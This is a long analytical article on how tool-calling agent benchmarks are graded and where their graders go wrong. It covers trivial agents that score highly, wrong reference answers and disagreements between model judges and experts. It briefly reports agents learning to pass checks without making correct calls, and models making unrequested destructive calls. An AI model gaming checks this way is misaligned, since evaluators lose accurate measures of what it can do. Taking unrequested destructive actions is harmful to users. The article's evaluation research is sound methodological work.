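Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. The agent being tested helps customers of an airline or an online shop and must follow a written policy, for example on which tickets it may refund. A language model plays the customer and can answer the agent's questions, unlike the scripted user in BFCL.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent might have to talk a customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. This version has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

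The main check in the airline and retail domains compares the final database with the one the reference calls produce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* notes that graders of this kind typically compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether two databases are identical, but a difference in an unimportant note fails the check just as a missing refund does.

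τ²-bench has five kinds of check, shown here with the refund example.

| Check | What it requires | Result for the agent's four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The final database equals the reference database | pass, or fail if the notes differ |
| Communication | The agent's messages contain the required text | pass if the agent writes "100" |
| Action matching | Every reference call appears in the conversation | fail, because the agent never refunds both items in one call |
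| Status assertions | Chosen conditions hold in the final state | pass if the conditions are that both items are refunded |
| Natural-language assertions | A description of the conversation is true | depends on what the agent told the customer |

Each task has a setting called `reward_basis`, which lists the checks that count. If every check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is the product of the listed checks. For airline and retail tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the rule as passing both the database and communication checks:

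```
reward = database × communication
```

An agent that refunds the right amount but leaves a different note gets 0 × 1 = 0. The choice of checks can also change the result. The agent with two separate refunds would pass a task that uses this formula but fail if the task also counted action matching.

The communication check looks for the required text anywhere in the agent's messages. It can easily pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. If the required text is "100", for example, "1000" passes and "one hundred dollars" fails.

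The final database also can't show whether the agent followed the policy. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that the agent must confirm with the customer before making it. The database is the same whether or not the agent asked. Natural-language assertions could check for this, but they need a model as a judge, and none of the airline and banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined counts them towards the reward. An agent could therefore pass these tasks without asking for confirmation, whereas asking could make it fail on BFCL.

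### An agent that does nothing

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket, find that the policy forbids the refund, and explain this to the customer. The correct final database is the same as the initial one, so if the task requires no particular text in the reply, an agent that returns an empty response also passes.

Zhu and colleagues tested two trivial agents on τ-bench. One did nothing, and the other output all the data in the database.

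| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

For comparison, they cite a score of 35% on the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out. The agent that did nothing scored higher. The agent that output everything scored slightly higher still, because some tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", or text that appears word for word in the database.

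Zhu and colleagues say that the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, but this is an upper limit, not an estimate for any real agent. An agent that checked the ticket and correctly refused the refund would pass the same tasks and deserve to. Finding out how many of GPT-4o's passes were correct refusals would require reading the conversations, because the final database doesn't record this.

The agent that does nothing looks even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds in only some attempts at a task scores lower as k increases. The agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any k.

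Two other designs mostly avoid this problem. BFCL fails any turn in which the model makes no call but the reference does, so an agent that does nothing could pass at most 3 of the 734 turns in the basic category. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, a program builds each task by breaking something, such as the customer's mobile data, and the only checks are assertions that it works again. Barres and colleagues also verified that no task counts as solved until every step of the solution is complete.

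### What Sierra has fixed

On 18 March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added voice conversations and a banking domain. The project's code page, *τ-Bench*, also lists more than 75 corrections to the airline, retail and banking tasks. The corrections removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback instructions. These changes should reduce how many correct runs fail because of a bad reference, but none of the listed types deals directly with inaction.

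Zhang and colleagues' audit, published in November 2026, suggests that the problem remains. They call the benchmark τ²-bench, but their copy includes the banking tasks, so it probably also has the March corrections. They tested the grader on 146 airline and banking tasks by altering each reference solution in ways that should or should not matter:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passes the reference and harmless variations, rejects inaction and every near-miss | 89 |
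| Rejects inaction but accepts at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Inaction passes the database check | 24 |

All 24 tasks in the last row are airline tasks in which the reference solution doesn't change the database. 23 of them have no required text either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on those. If the airline domain still has 50 tasks, as it did in 2025, that agent would score 46%, which is more than Zhu and colleagues found.

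A near-miss is a reference solution with one step removed or one argument changed to a neighbouring value. On the 33 tasks where the grader accepted at least one near-miss, it caught only 53% of them on average. Some of those it accepted may omit a lookup that the agent should have made before acting, such as checking whether a ticket qualifies for a refund. Skipping a lookup doesn't change the final state of the database, so comparing final states cannot detect it.

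The results are better on false failures. No task rejected a correct solution because of a harmless addition, such as an extra lookup, so state comparison solves the problem of additional calls. But Zhang and colleagues generated these variations mechanically from the reference solution and did not design them to cover cases where an agent writes its own note or splits a refund in two. The audit therefore gives little evidence about false failures of that kind.

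For tasks that reward inaction, the benchmark could include action matching in the grade, which would require the agent to look up the ticket before refusing. An agent that does nothing would then fail, but so would one that found the same information through a different function. Requiring a phrase such as "non-refundable" in the reply could also fail a correct agent, because it might explain the rule in other words. A simpler measure, which Zhu and colleagues include in their checklist, is to publish the scores of trivial agents next to the others. A reader who saw that GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks and an empty response scored 38% would know not to rely on the airline score alone.

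## Experts re-grade 496 agent runs

Empty responses and altered solutions can reveal a weak grader, but finding out how often it misjudges real agents requires someone to read what the agents did and decide whether they succeeded. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, three experts read 496 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

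The runs came from four benchmarks. Two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, give the agent its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Grader | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Kimi-K2.6 | database comparison and assertions | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | LLM judge, one claim at a time | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
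| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | structured comparison and state comparison | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | LLM judge, whole run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The samples are small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17% for τ²-bench and from 22% to 40% for LiveMCPBench. The experts spent a total of 89 hours on the review, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run, which isn't long for checking a conversation against a policy.

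The 18.5% counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't measure how far off the scores are. On τ²-bench, the experts found eight false failures and three false passes. Correcting all 11 would give the agent five more passes and raise its score by 4.5 points.

The auditors examined 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations. The agent passed 25, failed 20 because the final state didn't match the reference, and failed five because it made no call in a turn that needed one. Some of the 20 mismatches were real mistakes, such as a skipped action. Others came from punctuation, from fields irrelevant to the task, or from a conversation that ended before the agent could correct itself. The auditors don't report how many were of each kind, so a developer can't tell from the "state mismatch" label alone whether to fix the model or the benchmark.

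MCP-Atlas has a different weakness. Its judge is given only the agent's final answer and not the tool calls, so a correct guess scores the same as an answer the agent looked up. Scale, the company that runs MCP-Atlas, splits each reference answer into separate claims, and the judge scores the agent's answer on each one. The task passes if the average is at least 75%. Scale upgraded the judge in April 2026 and re-scored every model. An error rate measured with one version of the judge may not hold for another.

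### A correct total of $708

In one τ²-bench run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. There were two others, at $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. But the benchmark also required the text "1628" somewhere in the agent's messages, so the run failed.

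The auditors say the $1,628 includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel. They describe the text check as brittle, but a more flexible check wouldn't have helped, because the reference is wrong.

The audit lists all 112 τ²-bench runs as retail tasks, although this one is about flights. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed the original τ-bench tasks in *SABER*, and their airline corrections include one of the two cancelled reservations, XEHM4B. The airline domain had only 50 tasks in 2025, so the 112 runs can't all be different airline tasks either. The auditors may have mixed the two domains or taken the example from another set of runs. Until they clarify this, the 9.8% is not safe to quote as an error rate for retail.

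Cuadron and colleagues had corrected something else in what seems to be the same task. The reference upgraded a ticket to economy before cancelling it, but they read the policy as requiring an upgrade to business class.

### Two orders that the agent did not return

In another run, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The database stayed unchanged, which matched the reference, so the agent passed. The auditors count this as a false pass and an example of a grader that rewards inaction.

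This verdict is less certain than the one about the flights. If the reference leaves the database unchanged, whoever wrote it may have thought the agent should not make the return. Cuadron and colleagues' list contains two retail entries that look very similar. In these, the agent looks up two orders, and the customer apparently doesn't want the refund to go to PayPal. In the original reference, the agent still returned the items from one order. Cuadron and colleagues removed the return because they read the shop's policy as forbidding irreversible actions once the customer is being handed to a human. Under their correction, an agent that transfers the customer and returns nothing acts correctly.

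The auditors give no order numbers, so readers can't confirm that the tasks are the same. But Barres and colleagues write that many of the fixes in τ³-bench, released four months before the audit, came from Amazon's review. If the auditors' copy included this fix, the benchmark may have been right and the experts wrong. An expert would see a failure here if they went by what the customer asked for, but might see a success if they went by the policy.

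### Other reviews of the same tasks

Outside reviews support the finding that many τ-bench references were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. They estimate that errors in the data capped scores at about 70% for airline and 92% for retail. The cleaned-up airline test described on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. It drops the rest for problems such as wrong passenger details or a reference that cancels a flight against the policy.

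Some of the 24 corrections would not change a verdict. Several let the agent make its calls in a different order, and others delete unnecessary searches or calculations from the reference. Neither kind should normally affect the final database. Corrections to the data matter more. In one airline task, the reference included a charge for two bags that should have been free, so an agent that applied the baggage rules correctly would have left a different database and failed.

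Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote unclear instructions, such as one where a customer says to use "the credit card" but has two on file. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the revised airline tasks, up from 45.3% on the originals. Part of that gain must come from clearer requests rather than fairer grading, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

### The same agent scores 58% and 77%

LiveMCPBench had the highest disagreement rate, and its scores were also hard to reproduce. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or following a stock price, with 527 tools to choose from. Many tasks depend on live data and have several good solutions, so there is no fixed reference call. Instead, each task has a list of key points, the conditions a successful run must meet. The judge reads the key points and the record of the run, then returns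 success or failure.

People wrote or checked the key points in the original benchmark. The version the auditors ran has a model write new key points every time and uses the human notes only if that step fails. A second model call then gives the verdict.

The auditors ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same configuration. The agent passed between 55 and 73 of the 95 tasks (57.9% to 76.8%), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which grows as runs are added. At that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent would differ by about six points on average. In Mo and colleagues' original results, five models scored between 41% and 45%, each one task apart from the next. Those scores used a different judge and the checked key points, so they may be steadier, but a single run is still a poor basis for ranking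 the five models.

The spread cannot all be attributed to the judge, because every rerun repeated the whole process. The agent could take a different route, the live tools could return different data, the new key points could be stricter or looser, and the judge could change its verdict on a borderline case. Measuring the judge's share would require saving a single set of runs and grading it many times, first with fixed key points and then with new ones. The auditors describe this test but did not run it.

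If every task independently had a 69% chance of passing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. With real tasks it should be lower, since an agent will pass some nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. The observed standard deviation is 5.4 points, slightly above 4.7. With only 23 runs, the difference may be luck, or something such as a server outage may have affected whole runs at once.

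The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with the experts on 69% of runs. Mo and colleagues had measured about 75% for the same judge on runs by Claude models. The difference is five or six verdicts on 95 tasks, so the two results are fairly consistent. Their paper reports higher agreement for DeepSeek-V3, giving both 79% and 81%. Machine-written key points are probably not the main reason for the low agreement, because most judges in their study agreed with humans more often when using them. However, writing new key points for each run makes scores harder to compare.

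### Tool-Veritas: check the state first

The auditors also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which is separate from Zhang and colleagues' *Veritas*. Tool-Veritas uses fixed checks for anything observable in the system, such as whether a record exists, and an LLM judge only for the qualitative criteria those checks can't cover. Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and experts reviewed all 420 runs.

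| Model | Passes according to Tool-Veritas | Passes according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Tool-Veritas matched the experts' grades on 401 runs, or 95.5%. In all 19 errors, it failed a run that the experts considered successful. These errors made up about one in four of the 74 runs it failed, so its passes could be trusted, at least on these tasks, but its failures were much less reliable.

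Of the 348 runs that passed the fixed checks, 346 passed overall, so the judge had little effect on the grades. These results are therefore mostly evidence about state checks, and they don't show that a judge becomes reliable when it has a smaller job.

The table also shows that a grader's error rate depends on the agent. The same checks on the same tasks produced no errors for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-4o-mini. According to the experts, GPT-4o-mini did as well as GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6, but Tool-Veritas scored it three or four tasks lower. The main audit is harder to interpret as a result, because it used only one agent per benchmark. BFCL's 20.0% and τ²-bench's 9.8% come from different models as well as different graders, and another agent could have reversed their order.

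Tool-Veritas had easier runs to grade, so its 95.5% agreement with the experts isn't directly comparable to the 80% on BFCL or the 69% on LiveMCPBench. The experts passed 365 of its 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. That is as often as MCP-Atlas's judge agreed with them on its own tasks, and more often than BFCL's checker did on its own. The auditors acknowledge that the tasks and models differ, and they present the result as support for the design instead of a controlled comparison. A fairer test would be to write Tool-Veritas-style checks for the BFCL tasks and grade the same 200 runs again.

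### Re-grading BFCL in *Forethought*

In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used human review in a comparison that included their own system, also called Forethought. The system has five small fine-tuned models that break a request into steps, find the right function for each step and fill in its arguments. Ordinary code checks their outputs against fixed rules. A larger model then uses the resulting record to write the final response.

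Bhat and colleagues tested Forethought on BFCL version 4's basic multi-turn category, which has 200 conversations. Reviewers then read the failed runs and changed the verdict where they thought the grader was wrong. The table covers the five models tested both with and without Forethought. Each cell shows the official score, then the score after review.

| Model | On its own | With Forethought | Forethought's lead |
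|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 73.0 → 91.5 | 11.0 → 18.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 70.0 → 75.0 | 70.5 → 89.0 | 0.5 → 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0 → 69.5 | 64.0 → 90.0 | 3.0 → 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 → 61.5 | 70.5 → 87.5 | 24.0 → 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 → 56.0 | 67.0 → 85.5 | 28.5 → 29.5 |

The review widened Forethought's lead for all five models. With Kimi-K2.6, nearly all of the lead came from the review. With Haiku 4.5, the reviewers overturned 22 of the plain model's 76 failures and 37 of the 54 failures with Forethought. The review also moved Haiku with Forethought from four points behind plain Opus 4.7, a much larger model, to six points ahead.

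Under Bhat and colleagues' written rule, a failed run counts as a grading error only if the agent reached the same graded state by another valid route, lost credit only for surface formatting, or performed setup that the reference leaves out. The failure stands if the agent did something unrequested that had real side effects.

The rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement. In one of their examples, a user wants to search the folder `ResearchDocs` for files with "draft" in the name. The reference searches the folder from outside, while Forethought moves into the folder and searches there. Both find the same files, so the reviewers overturned the failure. But the agent is now in a different folder, which could matter if the user's next request depends on the location. In another, the reference fetches one support ticket by its number, while Forethought fetches all of the user's tickets.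 BFCL requires the reference's exact result to be among the results the model received, so this looks like a real false failure.

A flight booking is harder to grade. The user gives two city names, a card and an access token. Forethought looks up the airport codes, logs in to the travel service and books the flight, while the reference only gets the price and books. Bhat and colleagues argue that the lookups and the login were necessary setup. The lookups are harmless, and BFCL's checker would normally ignore them. But reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the login was setup or an unrequested change, because the user had already supplied an access token and logging in may change the stored account data.

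The uneven corrections may have an innocent cause: Forethought checks prerequisites before it acts, so it probably makes more setup calls than a plain model and is affected by this kind of strictness more often. The results for GEPA, other researchers' method for automatically improving a model's prompt, are also evidence against simple favouritism. With GEPA, Kimi-K2.6 rose from 70.0 to 87.5 after review, nearly as large a gain as with Forethought.

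But the review's design leaves room for bias. The reviewers read only failures, so they could raise scores but not correct false passes. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's development, and they say nobody outside has checked the new labels. They rightly treat the official scores as their main results. On those scores, Forethought still beats the plain model in all five pairs, although a half-point lead on a single run is not meaningful.

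### Who did the reviewing

Three of the audit's four authors, Bhat, Vaghasiya and Aali, also wrote *Forethought*, so the two papers are not independent. Bhat and Vaghasiya work at CoreThink AI. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) presents an earlier CoreThink agent and tests models on BFCL, τ-bench and τ²-bench. So the company develops systems that are scored on these benchmarks, and some of its staff now offer a rival benchmark. These ties don't make any particular verdict wrong, but they are a reason to want outside confirmation.

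Both papers also report three expert annotators and about 89 hours of work. The same people may have done both reviews. If so, the doubt about their independence applies to the audit too. The hours are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes per run, the audit's 496 runs would take all 89 hours. The 20 configurations in *Forethought* produced about 1,740 failed runs on this BFCL category. None of those runs came from the model that the audit used for the category. If the 89 hours covered only those failures, the reviewers had about three minutes for each.

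Cuadron and colleagues also tested their own product on tasks they had corrected. Their system, SABER, asks the user to confirm before any call that changes data. Its advantage grew on the corrected tasks in four of six comparisons and shrank in the other two. With GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the advantage fell from 17.3 points to 3.1. But because they corrected the tasks rather than reviewing individual outputs, the same references apply to every system, and anyone can inspect the changes and run another model. Reviewing outputs requires a new human decision for each failure, and a reviewer who knows which system produced an output can favour it without meaning to. Reviewers from outside the company could avoid this by grading a random mix of passes and failures with the systems' names removed, although Forethought's extra setup calls might still identify its outputs.

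## Graders that use text similarity, model judges or partial credit

Expert review is too slow for a benchmark with thousands of tasks, so designers have looked for automatic ways to accept correct calls that a strict comparison would reject. Six designs from 2025 and 2026 show the main options, which are to measure shared wording, have a language model judge the call, or score its parts separately.

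### Counting shared words

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks to one format and grades calls on all of them by the same rules. The grader first normalises the model's call and the reference call by putting dates into one format, treating text such as "40.7128" as a number, and ignoring capitals, punctuation, spaces and articles. If the two still differ, the model's call passes when the function names match and the arguments score at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L.

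ROUGE-L measures text overlap, and researchers first used it to evaluate summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The usual version doubles the length of this sequence and divides by the total number of words in the two texts, so identical texts score 1.

```
reference:  Refund 100 dollars to Ana today
model:      Refund 900 dollars to Ana today

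shared:     Refund ... dollars to Ana today    (5 words)
ROUGE-L  =  2 × 5 / (6 + 6)  =  0.83
```

The wrong amount passes, but "Give Ana her 100 dollars back today", which means the same as the reference, scores 0.46 and fails because it shares only three words with the reference in the right order. In any text of four or more words, a model can replace one word and still score at least 0.75, even if that word is the amount or the recipient. The vector comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' checker can at least match synonyms, but it can also pass a text that gets one decisive word wrong.

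How often this matters depends on which text the grader compares, which the paper doesn't specify. If the grader compares each value separately, `amount=900` has no word in common with `amount=100` and fails, so only longer values can be wrong and still score well. If it compares all the arguments as one text, the argument names count as shared words. A call with four one-word arguments would then have eight words, and could score 0.75 with two of the four values wrong. Anyone who reuses this metric should first check the code to see which text it compares.

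On single-turn tasks with 20 functions to choose from, the similarity step raised the eight models' argument scores by 13 to 21 points. The score of Liang and colleagues' own model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, rose from 31.6% to 52.4%, so about 40% of its credit came from calls that had failed the exact comparison. Liang and colleagues report no manual review of these calls, so the share that deserved to pass is unknown.

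The paper reports four totals, and their names can be misleading. Its headline result is a "strict precision" of 93.0%, which requires the right number of calls and the right function names but ignores the arguments. The score for calls with exactly matching arguments is 31.6%. That figure may be unfairly low, because one benchmark of requests to phone assistants supplies 70% of the test conversations. It rises to 52.9% when all seven benchmarks count equally.

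Even the comparison of function names is not fully strict, because normalisation deletes digits from them. The grader would treat `convert_to_mp3` and `convert_to_mp4` as the same function.

### Asking a judge about the arguments

A language model can recognise a reworded message and distinguish 900 from 100. PluginEval and ToolLIFT both use a model judge for this, but check function names with fixed rules.

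PluginEval contains 3,000 requests in Chinese, 500 of which should not trigger a particular tool, or any tool. The grader matches function names exactly. GPT-5.2 then compares the arguments of each matched pair, even if they are identical, unless one side has no arguments. Xu and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the reference as the only standard. The judge may use the request to decide whether two values mean the same thing, but it may not add requirements of its own. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but the judge should then follow the reference even when it is wrong.

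*ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a series of calls and grades each plan with ordinary code before using a model judge. The code passes a plan if every reference call has a counterpart with the same function name and equal required arguments. It fails a plan that lacks a required function or takes a value from the wrong kind of source, for example by making up an order number that an earlier call should supply. The judge grades only the remaining plans, most of which have an argument value that differs from the reference.

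In this order, the judge can't fail a plan that already matches, so adding it to the rules can raise the score but not lower it. But You and colleagues don't report how many passes came from the judge, and their account of the grading doesn't compare its verdicts with human ones. A lenient judge could have added several points without this being visible in the results.

Xu and colleagues checked their judge by having three reviewers each examine 300 of its verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 94% to 97% of them. However, they agreed with all 100 verdicts about missing or unwanted calls, which the grader can identify from function names alone. On the other 200, they agreed with 91.5% to 95.5%.

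The reviewers rejected between 1 and 5 of 100 outputs that the judge had passed, and disputed between 7 and 12 of 100 that it had failed because of their arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67.6% of the requests that needed a tool. If the same error rates applied and every disputed failure was really a success, its corrected score would be between 65.5% and 68.4%, which is close enough to the measured score for most purposes. The judge in LiveMCPBench agreed with experts much less often, but it has to assess whole runs.

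The table separates errors by type for the requests that needed a tool, which also shows detail that a single score would hide. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the share of requests with wrong arguments among those where the model made all the required calls.

| Model | Success | Missed a required call | Wrong arguments | Wrong arguments when no call was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
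| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% |

Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of argument errors, but this is because it so often fails to make a required call, which leaves fewer arguments to get wrong. When it does make all the calls, its arguments are worse than those of every model except Qwen3. It also made a call on 33.2% of the requests that should not have triggered one. Its main problem is therefore deciding when to call a tool, which a developer could not tell from the 49.2% alone.

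For all five models, the most common argument errors involved dates and times. UniToolCall can't measure this weakness because Liang and colleagues removed every tool whose schema mentions a date or time. They did so because the original benchmarks differ on whether a word like "tomorrow" should be converted to a date, and the removal made the grading fairer.

### Repairing an output before grading it

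Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, tested 18 models on 729 requests to chatbots in areas such as banking and aviation. A model sometimes had to choose from about 100 functions. The models are now old. The grading has three levels:

- **Syntax:** the output is valid JSON.
- **Structure:** the functions and argument names are right.
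- **Exact match:** the whole call, including the values, equals the reference.

A separate test asks the model only to name the functions, without any arguments.

Llama 3.1 70B named the right functions for 86.1% of the requests and wrote valid JSON for 96.7%. But only 29.9% of its calls had the right structure, and 24.5% matched exactly. Most of the loss came at the structure level, but someone who saw only the exact-match figure might think the model was bad at choosing functions.

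Some of that loss may come from inconsistent formatting in the reference answers. In the paper's examples, one reference puts the parameters in a plain JSON object, while others put the object inside a list. If the grader treats these layouts as different, a model could fail despite having the right functions, names and values.

When an output is not valid JSON, the grader prompts a language model to repair it or convert it from another format. In one case, Mistral-Nemo wrote a call and then added a comment about an assumption it had made, which made the JSON invalid. Deleting the comment is reasonable if the benchmark tests how well models choose functions and arguments. But a repair could complete a value the model left unfinished, and the model would then get credit for something it did not write. Song and colleagues don't report how many outputs they repaired, or what the scores would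 have been without repair.

Another of their experiments suggests that repair can make a large difference. They asked some of the models to write YAML, another data format, instead of JSON. None of Mistral-Small's outputs were valid YAML, yet 16.0% matched the reference exactly when the tool descriptions were also in YAML, and 18.5% did when the descriptions were in JSON. An output that cannot be parsed cannot match anything, so these passes must have depended on repair or conversion. When Mistral-Small wrote JSON, 98.6% of its outputs were valid and 16.0% matched. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores could not tell that the model never wrote valid YAML and that an application expecting YAML would have rejected every answer.

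Formatting can matter this much on other benchmarks too. In *UniACE*, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3% when the model used a structured tool-calling interface instead of writing its actions as text. The paper attributes most of the gain to fewer parsing failures. Benchmark developers who repair outputs should publish scores from before and after repair, since the scores before repair show how the model would do in an application without it.

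CallNavi's grader also skips the values of arguments that depend on an earlier call's result or are free text with no single right answer. The reference contains a placeholder for these values. This avoids false failures, but the hardest requests are hard because the model must pass on the right result, and the grader doesn't check that. The grader from You and colleagues handles dependent arguments better because it requires each one to name the earlier function that supplies its value, which it can check without running anything.

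Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the outputs against the references. Across the models, its scores had a correlation of 0.934 with the exact-match scores, so the two methods rank models similarly, but they may still disagree on individual outputs. GPT-4o gave Llama 3.1 70B 58.3%, more than twice its exact-match score of 24.5%, and gave its own outputs 91.3%, compared with 71.1% by exact match. Without human verdicts, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from exact match rejecting correct outputs and how much from GPT-4o accepting wrong ones.

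### Grading without a reference call

A wrong reference can mislead both a judge and an exact comparison. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, avoid this by checking each call only against the request and the list of available functions. The evaluator asks three questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Is the function on the list?
2. Does the call have all the required arguments, and none that the schema doesn't define?
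3. Does the request support the argument values?

A company could run the same checks on real requests, which have no recorded right answer. But a call can pass all three and still be wrong. Suppose a user writes "Transfer $100 from Ana to Ben". The call `transfer(sender="Ben", recipient="Ana", amount=100)` passes because the function exists, no argument is missing, and every value appears in the request, but it would send the money from Ben to Ana. A call to a different function, such as one that only schedules a transfer, could also pass if its arguments were suitable, because the first check is whether the function is available, not whether it is the right one.

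The third check can also reject correct calls, because it compares words and numbers rather than meanings. If a user asks to sell half of 150 shares, the correct number is 75, which doesn't appear in the request. The evaluator excludes some values that a model has to infer, but Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test for equivalent meaning.

They used the three checks to study how the number of available functions affects six small open models, with lists of 5 to 3,000 functions. On tasks from BFCL, the pass rate fell from 62.6% with short lists to 9.1% with lists of 100 or more. As the lists grew, more calls failed the first check because the function name was missing or not on the list. This suggests that showing the model fewer functions could help, whereas a high failure rate on the third check would point to a problem with the arguments.

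A second experiment shows the risk of relying on such checks alone. The models could try up to 15 times, and after each failure they learned only that the answer was wrong. The average pass rate rose from 43.8% to 58.6%. Garimella and colleagues also compared the final calls with the references using F1, which combines the share of the model's calls that are right with the share of the reference calls that it made. F1 rose only from 51.1% to 54.0%, so the models improved mostly at passing the checks, not at making the right calls. The checks can catch many bad calls before they run, but rewarding a model for passing them might produce plausible calls instead of correct ones.

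### Extra calls that go unpunished

In *T1-BENCH* (2026), by Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, an agent helps a simulated customer with things like flights, hotels and restaurants. The agent passes a conversation if it meets three conditions:

- It makes every reference call.
- It supplies every reference argument.
- Its calls produce every output that the reference calls produce.

All three conditions measure recall, the share of the reference that the agent reproduced, but not precision, the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference. An agent could therefore book the right hotel, cancel it, and still pass. It could also pass after booking the wrong hotel and then the right one, because the grader compares each reference call with the agent's closest attempt. The customer would end up with no room in the first case and two in the second. A grader that compared final states would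 catch both mistakes.

The pass rule treats an extra search, which would be harmless, the same as an extra cancellation. Kovalenko and Redchych found on BFCL that models make destructive calls that weren't requested.

The other designs treat extra calls in different ways. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana $100, and the reference contains only that payment. The table shows what happens under each paper's written rules if the agent makes the payment correctly but also does something else. RGFC is missing because it covers only single calls.

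| Grader | Pays Ana twice | Pays Ana once and deletes her from the contacts |
|---|---|---|
| UniToolCall, strict precision | fail | fail |
| UniToolCall, flexible argument score | 100% | 50% |
| PluginEval | pass | pass |
| ToolLIFT | pass | pass |
| T1-Bench | pass | pass |
| CallNavi, exact match | fail | fail |

UniToolCall's flexible score is the number of matching calls divided by the number of calls the model made. As the formula is written, a model that makes the same payment twice gets full marks, because both calls match the single reference call. Pairing each reference call with only one of the model's calls would fix this.

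PluginEval records unneeded functions but counts them as errors only on requests that should not trigger a tool. You et al. tell their judge to ignore extra calls and extra arguments, so a payment with an unrequested `repeat="monthly"` would pass.

T1-Bench is much stricter about outputs, which must be identical to those of the reference calls. None of the 12 models passed any conversation that involved 8 or 11 kinds of service. Winata and colleagues made these tasks deliberately ambiguous so that the agent must work out what the customer wants. An ambiguous request may have several reasonable answers, but the grader accepts only one set of outputs, so some of the failures could be false. Reading a few of the failed conversations would help settle this, since there are only ten such tasks.

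Human reviewers rated 60 of the conversations to check a separate judge that scores helpfulness and coherence from 1 to 5, but no one checked the pass rule this way. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the human ratings, at 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence.

The judge's scores are also a poor guide to whether an agent completes its tasks. GPT-5.4-nano received 4.38 out of 5 for helpfulness, although it succeeded in all three attempts on only 7.2% of tasks. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in all three attempts on slightly more tasks, 8.6%, but received only 3.39 for helpfulness.

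### When partial credit overstates ability

Most of these benchmarks report scores for parts of the task as well as for the whole. The two can be very far apart.

| System and tasks | Partial score | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, multi-turn tasks in UniToolCall | 39.4% of calls name the right function | 0% of conversations have all the right functions |
| GPT-5.4, T1-Bench | 91.2% of reference calls made | 21.0% of tasks passed in all three attempts |
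| ToolNet with Llama-3.1-8B, Seal-Tools | F1 of 92.6% for function names | 0.5% of plans correct |

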